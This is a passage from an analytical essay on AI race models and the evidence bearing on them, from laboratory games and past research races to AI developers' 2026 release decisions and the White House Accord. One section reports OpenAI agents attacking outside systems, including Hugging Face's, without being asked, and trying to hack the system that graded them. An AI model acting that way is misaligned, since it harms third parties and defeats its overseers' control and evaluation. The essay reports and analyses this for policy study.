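- the probability after a 12-month pause is above about 49%
- more than about 79% of the danger comes from having a capable system rather than from advancing.

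The race persists despite these failures. In a short takeoff, the same total danger falls in fewer months, so a laboratory can reduce its exposure by getting through the takeoff faster. If Gan keeps the original advantage for a one-year lead, laboratories facing a nine-month takeoff race even harder, putting 95% of their computing power into capability research. When the full-speed probability is low, discounting and the sharing of danger are enough to push them past 50%, even without a contest for a prize.

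The 11.8% limit matters because surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median probabilities of 5% to 10%. Those surveys were not specifically about a full-speed takeoff, which Gan expects to be more dangerous, but someone who put the risk of one at 10% could not use the main calibration.

The case for delay also depends on safety research. If that research achieved nothing, a longer takeoff would only add exposure to risk, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

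### What random discoveries would add

Bostrom and Gan both assume that safety improves smoothly. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and halves steadily every year, the best delay is 3.9 years and the risk at deployment is 3.4%. If the risk instead halves with each safety discovery, and discoveries arrive at random, once a year on average, the average risk after the same delay is 7.2%. It is higher because one discovery fewer than expected raises the risk by more than one extra discovery lowers it.

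A decision-maker who watches for discoveries can do better. The best plan is to deploy after the fourth discovery, when the risk is 3.1%. This takes four years on average, but there is a one in seven chance that it takes less than two years and a one in twelve chance that it takes more than seven.

| Progress | When to deploy | Chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful deployment |
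|---|---|---|
| Smooth | After 3.9 years | 88% |
| Random | After 3.9 years | 84% |
| Random | After 4.8 years, the best fixed date | 85% |
| Random | After the fourth discovery | 88% |

Random progress makes almost no difference to how well this decision-maker does, as long as the deployment date can change. It is a bigger problem for a pause of fixed length, since there is a 37% chance that no discovery would occur during a one-year pause.

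Random progress would also usually put one competitor in a race ahead of the others. The three laboratories in Gan's model are identical and finish on the same date, so chance affects only who wins the prize. If breakthroughs were random, all three might change speed depending on who was ahead, but the model rules this out by fixing their research shares. Tan models a randomly fluctuating prize but does not work out the best date to deploy or the value of being able to wait, leaving both to future research.

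Bostrom's formula can be extended to include a rival that might deploy at any moment. Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year and the rival has a 10% chance of deploying each year. If the rival's version is as dangerous as the decision-maker's own, the risk threshold for deploying stays at 19%, because people face the same risk whoever deploys. If the rival's version is always 1.5 times as dangerous, the threshold rises to 30%, and the planned delay from a starting risk of 50% falls from 9.4 years to 4.8. A decision-maker who also wanted to avoid losing the race would deploy even sooner.

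## Evidence from laboratory races and past research races

Race models depend on claims about behavior, such as that a laggard will gamble or that the fear of losing leads to early release. Researchers have tested some of these claims using laboratory games and records of real research. None of their studies combines random discoveries, a knowledge limit and a shared disaster, so each tests only part of a model like the one by Stafford and colleagues.

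### A laboratory race between safe and unsafe development

The closest experiment to a risky technology race is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. They recruited people online, paired them and asked each person to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

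Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Suppose the maximum risk of a setback is 90% and the race lasts nine rounds, the average length. Two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 99 points, even with a 10% risk of a setback. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7 points. If the maximum risk is 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each, slightly more than if both always chose Safe.

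Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels.

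Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a statistically significant but fairly small difference from the other groups. The lower risk may not explain all of the difference, since this group was added later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two.

By a rough calculation from these figures, a winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate would have faced a setback risk of about 51% in the 90% group, 33% in the 60% group and 6% in the 10% group. Players chose Unsafe a little more often when it was much safer, but this risk compensation was not nearly enough to cancel out the improvement. The result is closer to the partial erosion that Modeling Cooperation expects than to the complete reversals in Stafford and colleagues' game. This may be because the players could adjust their risk gradually, by choosing Unsafe in more or fewer rounds.

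### Responding to a rival and falling behind

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They had not registered these analyses in advance, so the findings are better treated as hypotheses to test in another experiment.

The clearest pattern was that players became more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival did. In a simple version of the analysis, the effect was large enough to turn a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe into a 70% chance. It was weaker in the type of analysis that the researchers had registered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. There, for a player whose own last choice was Safe, a 50% chance became only 57%, with a p-value of 0.057. (A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by luck if there were none, and researchers usually look for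 a value below 0.05.)

The players seem to have responded directly to their rival's last move, which the Markov strategies in most race models rule out. Copying a rival's last move can spread recklessness, but it can also support restraint. Of the four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compared, starting with Safe and then copying the rival was the only equilibrium when the maximum risk was 90%. Real players at that level of risk were much less careful than two players following this strategy, who would never choose Unsafe.

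The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. The p-value was 0.048 when the analysis included the player's first choice of the race and 0.113 when it didn't. When a player's own last choice had been Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

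Laggards in this experiment had a reason to choose Unsafe besides catching up. Losers could not suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points in every round at no risk. Laggards in Stafford and colleagues' game do not have this protection.

The experiment left out two other features of that game. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody had to fear a rival's carelessness. Each choice also moved a company a fixed distance, so progress was certain. The results therefore give some evidence of how people react to a rival's conduct and position, but not of how long they would wait for a discovery.

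### Whether laggards give up

Economists have run other experiments in which progress is random, but these measure how much players spend on research, not how much danger they accept. They test the prediction that a player who is behind will work less hard than the leader, or even drop out.

Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model of a race in stages and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. The race also did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Players who were level did invest more as they approached the end, which fits the theory. But investment generally rose with progress, for reasons Zizzo could not explain, so the level players' increase may have had little to do with rivalry.

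Leaders did better in an experiment reported in *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010), where the races had several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, a small change in the rules of such a race can determine whether competition continues or one firm stays in front while total research falls. The players responded to such changes much less than the theory predicts, and in most versions of the race one player gained a lasting lead.

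An earlier report on this work, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2006), found that investment was highest when rivals were close, though rivalry itself was not the main reason. The pattern could arise because people make mistakes, choosing better options more often but not always, which economists call a *quantal response*. In a further experiment, described in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players built up knowledge until they reached a target. Players who were level again made the most effort, then leaders, then followers.

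So laggards tend to ease off, but less reliably and less completely than some theories predict. Easing off doesn't necessarily make them less dangerous. A laggard that spends less on research also learns more slowly, which in Stafford and colleagues' game would make waiting less attractive and gambling more attractive.

In the worked example, the laggard switches from never gambling to always gambling at an enmity of 0.79. Given the finding that people respond only weakly to small changes in the rules, real decision-makers would probably change their behavior more gradually, and some would gamble when waiting is the better choice in theory. Under the same rules, a laggard that gambled by mistake in one period out of ten would raise the overall disaster risk in a gap from 7% to about 12%. If it gambled in half of all periods, the risk would be about 28%. A race that looks safe in equilibrium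 may therefore be much less safe among people who sometimes misjudge their position.

### Rushed work in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and they often compete to publish a shape first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures, to test whether competition makes the work worse. The archive scores every structure on objective measures, such as the finest detail the experimental data can show, so researchers can separate the quality of the work from the importance of the protein.

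Hill and Stein measured each structure's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite it, using only facts that a researcher would have known before starting. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential had about a 10% chance of being in a race between teams, compared with 6% for those at the 10th percentile. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

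Hill and Stein considered whether important proteins are simply harder to work on. Adjusting for the size and complexity of each structure reduced the difference in quality by only a tenth, and the difference remained when they compared projects led by the same scientist. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less to lose if someone else finishes first. These groups took longer over high-potential structures. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but much less steeply.

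| Comparison | Difference in time | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| High-potential against low-potential structures, ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same comparison, after subtracting the difference found in structural-genomics groups | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human against other proteins, as a measure of competition | About 2 months shorter | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
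| Scientists told to expect a rival against scientists told not to | 6 months shorter | 3.4% lower on a checklist |

The second row is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition, and they consider it conservative because structural-genomics groups may also compete a little. The third row uses the fact that human proteins are no more complex than others, but more teams race to solve them because they have more medical uses.

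The last row comes from a survey of 309 structural biologists. Hill and Stein asked them to imagine a project with promising early results and randomly told them that the chance of a rival team was either below 10% or above 90%. Those told a rival was unlikely planned to spend 17 months finishing the work, compared with 11 months for those told one was likely. The group with the longer timeline also planned slightly more checks, such as repeating key experiments. In a larger survey of 8,237 researchers, competition shortened the planned time in every field. But fewer than one in ten of those contacted replied, and stated plans are weaker evidence than actual behavior.

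These results support the theory of maturing ideas, including its assumption that time improves the work. Hill and Stein note that this assumption may fail in fields where quality comes from random breakthroughs instead of steady effort. An extra month would then often produce nothing, so rushing would do less damage to a typical project.

### What second place costs

A structural biologist who comes second in a race still gets a good deal of the reward, whereas in many race models the loser gets nothing. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), which reported on Hill and Stein's research, second-place projects are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and the papers receive 21% fewer citations. Scientists seem to fear a much larger loss. They expected a scooped project to receive 59% fewer citations, according to a summary of the same article by iSchools, an association of university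 information schools.

A mistake of this size could make researchers publish much too early. In the earlier example, two researchers publish after two years because the loser gets nothing. If a scooped researcher instead publishes at once and loses only 21% of the idea's value, the best time to publish is after about 5.4 years, but a researcher who expects to lose 59% will publish after 3.0 years. The models usually assume that each side knows how bad it would be to lose, so they leave out this reason to hurry.

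Other scientists can repair rushed work. Hill and Stein estimate that later versions of the same structures eventually recover about three-quarters of the lost quality. But an improvement usually requires a new experiment, and they put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Until someone redoes the work, a poor structure may be of little use for designing drugs. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories do not meet one suggested standard of detail for that purpose.

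Structural biology therefore provides good evidence that rivals hurry, but less evidence about how they would weigh the risk of a catastrophe, because a flawed protein structure does not destroy the laboratory that published it or its competitors. Scientists might be more careful than structural biologists are if a mistake could lead to a shared disaster.

### Disk drives, drugs and patents

Makers of computer disk drives competed for decades to store more data in less space. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader did. This fits models in which a laggard works harder and counts against those in which a lead tends to grow. The effect was weaker where rivalry probably mattered less, for example when firms made drives for their own computers, which suggests that firms were responding to their competitors.

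The disk-drive laggards behaved differently from most of the laggards in the laboratory, possibly because a firm that missed one generation of drives could try to win the next, while many patent races have a single finish line. Chance may also explain some of the changes in position, since the amount of data firms could fit on a disk grew partly at random. Innovating more is not the same as taking more risks with safety, so the study offers only indirect support for the idea of a frustrated laggard.

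Drug research looks less like a race. *Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) used internal data on individual research programs at ten large pharmaceutical companies. If each company had been matching its rivals, their spending should have moved together, but it did so only weakly after accounting for outside events that affected every company.

Cockburn and Henderson also found that a company's research was more productive when its rivals were getting results. In a winner-take-all race, one would expect it to be less productive, because each success leaves less for others to discover. They conclude that knowledge was spreading between the companies. This conflicts with the assumption in Stafford and colleagues' game that each side's discoveries are independent. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports that players invested more after rounds in which they had benefited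 from a rival's knowledge, which suggests that learning from a rival can encourage further research.

Cockburn and Henderson caution that their results do not rule out strategic behavior, because theories of competition are consistent with many different patterns. For example, a company might decide not to respond to a rival's spending because it expects to learn from what the rival finds.

Luck in one race can also affect the next. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, developed a way to identify races in patent records and found that they are common, especially in information technology. To separate the effect of winning from that of being a better company, they compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. The winners did more follow-on research, and it stayed closer to the subject of the original patent. A small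 difference in timing can therefore have lasting effects on what firms study. Most of the risky-race models leave this out because they end when someone wins.

### The race for the atomic bomb

The American and British effort to build an atomic bomb began largely as a race against Germany, but for most of the war only the Americans and British were racing. In mid-1942, the Americans moved from research to production. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They continued only small-scale work on nuclear reactors.

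The Allies took more than two years to establish that there was no German atomic bomb. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) describes a gradual change in opinion.

| Date | Allied views of the German program |
|---|---|
| June 1942 | Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, warns that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943 |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German program is going nowhere |
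| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, replies that the evidence is too indirect to accept as final |
| February 1944 | Secretary of War Henry Stimson tells members of Congress that the United States is "probably in a race with the enemy" |
| June 1944 | Stimson describes the race to some of the same people in the past tense |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, leading an Allied scientific mission in Europe, concludes that Germany has no bomb and will not have one soon |
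| Spring 1945 | The capture of German scientists and equipment settles the matter |

Compton had seen no intelligence about Germany, so he assumed that German scientists knew as much as the Americans and had started earlier. The assumption was reasonable in 1942, since the two programs had been at a similar stage, but it also supported his case for faster work. Groves later had much better information but still treated the absence of evidence for a German bomb as inconclusive. Preston (2017) attributes the scale of the Allied effort to this uncertainty and fear of the worst case.

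German nuclear scientists made the opposite mistake by thinking their work was well ahead of everyone else's. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) examined secret recordings of ten of these scientists, whom the British held at Farm Hall, a country house. When they heard about Hiroshima, several refused at first to believe that the weapon was atomic. German intelligence may have known a little more, but in early 1945 it was still asking an agent in the United States, whose radio the FBI controlled, where the Americans made heavy water, a material used in some reactors. The Americans had already built huge reactors that did not need it.

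In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and were not citing his discovery. He concluded that the Americans must be working on fission in secret.

Stafford and colleagues assume that both sides can see each other's knowledge levels, an assumption that failed badly in this case. The Americans might have felt less pressure if they had known how little Germany was doing, while news of the American project might have persuaded the Germans to try harder. Germany had given the bomb a low priority partly because the Germans thought nobody could build one in time.

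In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm whose rival has dropped out eventually stops too, once it learns this and the danger is great enough. The American bomb project did not slow down as the German threat faded. By the end of 1944, even the scientists designing the bomb at Los Alamos seem to have realized that Germany would not be the target. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only one who left. He later said that his reason for being there was gone, although Wellerstein notes that historians have suggested other motives too.

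The project continued because its purpose had changed from deterring a German bomb to attacking Japan, which had no bomb. Rotblat told Makhijani, who has written about the project's history, that the scientists had never worried about a Japanese bomb. Wellerstein reports that Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, said in a June 1943 discussion with President Roosevelt that the program's emphasis would shift if the target were Japan instead of Germany.

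The American atomic bomb program is an imperfect test of the race models because they assume that the only enemy is the rival developer. After Germany fell out of the race, the United States still had a war to win and so had reason to hurry. But the case does show that a race can create a program that has other reasons to continue. Fear of a German bomb helps explain why the Americans started so quickly, but not why they went ahead with the first test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

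## What AI developers' release decisions show

In 2026, AI developers repeatedly had to choose between releasing a new system that might do serious harm, releasing something weaker, and waiting. This is the central choice in the race models. Outsiders learn about these decisions mostly from company announcements and news reports, which are much better evidence of what a company did than of why.

### Whether progress comes in steps

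In Stafford and colleagues' game, knowledge stays at one level for a while and then jumps. Electronic components seem to improve similarly. M'Hamdi and Jeong (*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, 2026) used about 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogs to track the best performance on sale each year, such as the speed of the fastest memory chips. They counted a year as a substantial advance if the best performance improved by more than about 26%. Among the 29 capabilities they examined most closely, 78% of the runs of consecutive advance years lasted only one year. Where they could follow a capability for two more years after an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the three-year improvement on average.

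Random discovery could produce these results. If the chance of an advance is *p* every year, regardless of the previous year, a proportion 1 − *p* of runs will last one year, so a 22% annual chance would produce the observed 78% of single-year runs. But a regular product cycle would also produce short runs. And because every three-year window starts with an advance, the first year's share is bound to look large.

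M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to forecast advances in 204 capabilities. Adding data on the range of products on sale and competition between manufacturers did not improve forecasts that used the history of the best performance. So a company watching its rivals' products might learn little about when the next advance will come.

For a typical capability, only about 1.5% of products came close to the best performance. Manufacturers sell weaker components for many reasons, including what it would cost customers to redesign a product around a new part. A weak product is therefore poor evidence that its maker is being cautious, and the same is true of AI.

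It is harder to say whether AI progress comes in steps. Users see steps because companies release one model at a time, even if the underlying research moves smoothly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described AI's abilities as growing smoothly. But in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that progress had become "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI.

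If that explanation is right, the race model's constant chance of discovery is wrong for AI, because an actor that knows more also learns faster. In the earlier example, where each side had a 25% chance of a discovery per period, a laggard one step behind caught up 43% of the time before the leader finished. If better AI raised the leader's chance to 50%, the laggard would catch up only 20% of the time. The leader would gain much less if the laggard's own research could use AI that was nearly as good.

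### Models held back from the public

Several developers delayed models in 2026 or restricted who could use them.

| Model | What the developer did | Stated concern | Known timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Limited access | Skill at finding weaknesses in computer security | Announced in April, access still limited in early May |
| OpenAI's Astra | Paused some internal work, delayed wider release, then restricted some features | Possible ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks alone | Pause announced August 7, restrictions reported September 1 |
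| A new OpenAI model | Delayed release | Security concerns among its researchers | Announced in late September |
| Anthropic's next model | Delayed the start of its main training | AI that improves itself too quickly | At least six weeks, from November to January |

The limit on access to Mythos came partly from outside Anthropic. By early May, the White House had opposed the company's plan to let more people use the model, according to Claims Journal (2026). Judging by the small number of users alone could therefore overstate how far below its knowledge limit Anthropic wanted to stay.

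The decision about Astra looks more like the one in Stafford and colleagues' game. OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Under the company's safety framework, a model is at the critical level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

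IT之家's *OpenAI：因网络安全风险，延缓Astra模型发布* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Astra as the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI decided to treat the model as critical because it could not tell whether it was. Actors in the race game know the exact odds of a disaster for every version they could deploy, whereas OpenAI had built Astra without knowing how dangerous it was. Further testing was one of the few ways to find out.

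OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security standards. It isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored it for dangerous actions even during training. It also arranged for government agencies and AI safety organizations to test the model. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company was working hard toward a public release but needed a little more time. He also said the company did not think limiting the best models to a few people was a good strategy.

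Less than four weeks later, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI considered Astra considerably better at cyber tasks than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and planned to restrict those features when it released the model. This resembles partial deployment, because most people would in effect get a less capable version of the model.

In late September, OpenAI delayed a new model because its researchers had raised security concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI kept competing despite the delay. That same week, it launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant.

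These cases show that developers sometimes stay below their knowledge limit. They are weaker evidence of how far one developer is ahead of another. Anthropic announced Mythos's cyber abilities in April, about four months before OpenAI announced Astra's in August. That gap is an unreliable measure of Anthropic's lead because the companies were describing different models and tests, and each chose when to announce.

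### Risks before a public release

In the race game, a technology can cause a disaster only after an actor deploys it to gain an advantage. AI developers can use a model for their own research long before the public sees it, so a model that nobody outside the company can use may already be deployed in the game's sense.

It can also do damage at that stage. In an incident earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei's essay describes the agents as a collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The grading suggests that this happened in testing or training, not in customer use. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Astra was not involved. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe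 incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, OpenAI did not act on everything its staff knew. The race models treat each developer as a single actor with one level of knowledge, so they leave out the possibility that a company takes more risk than it realizes because its executives dismiss staff warnings.

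Fudenberg and Koh cite work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as evidence of a gap between companies' internal and public models. If the Hugging Face incident happened during testing or training, it counts against their assumption that internal models create no risk.

Short lags add little to the temptation to race in secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's main illustration, firms can hold to a slower pace only if the danger is at least 5% a year. By the illustration's formulas, a one-month lag raises that minimum to about 5.1%, and a three-month lag raises it to about 5.3%. OpenAI had Astra for at least 25 days before the reported plan for a restricted release. A gap of that length would give a cheating company only a small lead, but it is long enough for an accident to happen.

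### How rivals affect restraint

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up:

- Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

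Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step makes a company easier to check but doesn't require it to slow down. The steps that would limit speed depended on other companies and governments, much as the race models would predict.

Rivals responded quickly. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access too, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company supplies Anthropic with data center capacity, wrote "Dario is right." The four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

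So one company's announcement influenced what others said and drew at least one matching commitment on access. This better fits models in which one side's restraint can change the other's behavior than Tan's model, in which the rival accelerates whatever happens. But a company can endorse a slower pace without giving up much. OpenAI gave up more when it paused Astra a month earlier, before any rival had promised to do the same.

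Views about rivals also changed during the year. Amodei had earlier called it untenable to slow AI substantially, because authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped. In September he argued for slowing down, citing the faster pace of progress and the Hugging Face incident. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still rejected a complete pause, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also argued that the United States was far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model can likewise slow down for a while without losing its lead.

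In November, Anthropic also committed to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic adopted on its own is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if every company had to do the same. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

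Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that getting from the start of rapid self-improvement to the capabilities that worry him would take six more generations of Claude models. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

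Amodei wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety. Anthropic's own wait is far shorter, while the waits under the proposed law might add up to one year. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

The wait may have another benefit that the totals leave out. It applies only to capabilities research, so safety researchers can study the new model from the first day. Bostrom expected safety work to progress fastest just after a powerful system comes into existence, so a short wait then might be worth more than the same delay earlier.

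The training delay is also likely to have little effect if no one else follows. In Gan's main calibration, if one of three laboratories finished six weeks later, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74%, before counting any response from its rivals. Delaying one training run may postpone the final date by less than that, since researchers can use the time to prepare a better run.

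### Stated motives

Anthropic explains its conduct as a "race to the top", Amodei's term for competing on safety in the hope that other companies will copy its practices. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know the reason. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and he has an obvious stake in it.

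He also concedes that although a leading company has more influence over its rivals, it speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz argues that the company induces others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and that this is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, only the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down. This gives some support to the case for being ahead, but only for a leader that does slow down, and the leader may not be the company that talks most about safety.

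Critics suspect commercial motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei's September essay made the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. A rule that slows every developer can protect the leader's position, so a leading company would be expected to ask for one whether or not its motives are commercial.

Decisions that hurt a developer commercially are more informative than its statements, but outsiders can't easily judge how much they hurt. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. But the company's share price was up about 8% in early trading after the November announcement. Investors apparently did not expect the new limits to hurt the company much, although share prices move for many reasons. How much a delay hurts the company also depends on whether the model would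 have been ready anyway, which only the company and perhaps its embedded evaluators can tell.

OpenAI's motives are also hard to separate. The company cited security when it slowed Astra, and the stricter controls are consistent with that. But it had just had an embarrassing incident and faced growing government interest in models that could be used for hacking. It could have feared an accident, bad publicity or regulation, and any of these could have led to that decision.

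### Government reviews and the White House Accord

The US government became more involved in model releases during 2026, mostly through voluntary arrangements. In May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). On June 2, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary way for developers to work with the government before widely releasing frontier models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues noted in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the order could become a basis for stronger federal oversight.

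The leading companies met officials in August and left with a new voluntary framework for reviewing their models. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), the government kept the rules private. This secrecy makes it harder for a company to interpret a rival's delay. The rival may have chosen to be careful, which suggests it might also hold back if others do, or it may be waiting for the government.

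On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what their models can do and how well they behave, especially in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
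- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The one-page Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions that the commitments might later become law. Amodei called it "a start", and Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because it does not limit how fast companies develop AI and a laboratory still gains as much as before by going faster. The Accord could still reduce the danger by getting companies to do more safety work. In Gan's model, if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The laboratories would offset part of the gain by raising the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same amount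 of safety work and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4%.

Gan's model does not measure whether auditors and board committees do their jobs well. The Accord does not require companies to publish their audit results. If the results stay private, the audits may improve safety inside each company without reassuring its competitors.

### Limits on capability, speed and safety

Most of the rules that companies have adopted or proposed would limit speed or require a safety check. None of the rules in the table sets a fixed ceiling on capability.

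| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security conditions for work on Astra | Adopted by one company | Safety margin, since work must wait for safeguards |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, no penalties | Neither speed nor capability, but adds safety checks |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Adopted by one company as an experiment | Speed of AI-assisted research |
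| A 60- to 90-day wait for every frontier developer | Proposed by Amodei | Speed of AI-assisted research |
| Mandatory tests, with power to block unsafe models | Proposed by Anthropic | Safety margin |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft bill | Speed, by allowing limits on how fast capabilities grow |

A mandatory test resembles the safety margin in the earlier worked example, which reduced the risk much more than a uniform ban on the most capable version. A company that understands its model well could release it, while a less careful company with an equally capable model could not. But OpenAI's uncertainty about Astra shows how difficult the test could be. If a developer cannot rule out that its own model is dangerous, an inspector will often have to decide without knowing whether it is. A waiting period is easier to check because it requires only a date and a record of how the company used the model,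 though it treats well-understood and poorly understood models alike.

A common limit on speed would also need the government's help. Amodei notes that some agreements between companies to slow down could create legal problems, and Gan makes a related point about competition law. The US Justice Department weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standards instead of banning them outright. An agreement about the pace of research also differs from one to raise prices or restrict output, but it might still be illegal.

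Amodei also wants states to be free to pass laws stronger than any federal law, and opposes exempting companies from liability just because they followed safety rules. Liability would make a developer take into account some of the harm it does to others. It is less useful against the worst disasters, because a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets.

The same essay supports three bills to restrict China's access to advanced chips. These would slow a laggard rather than the leaders. That would give the leaders more time, but it could also make the laggard more willing to take risks.
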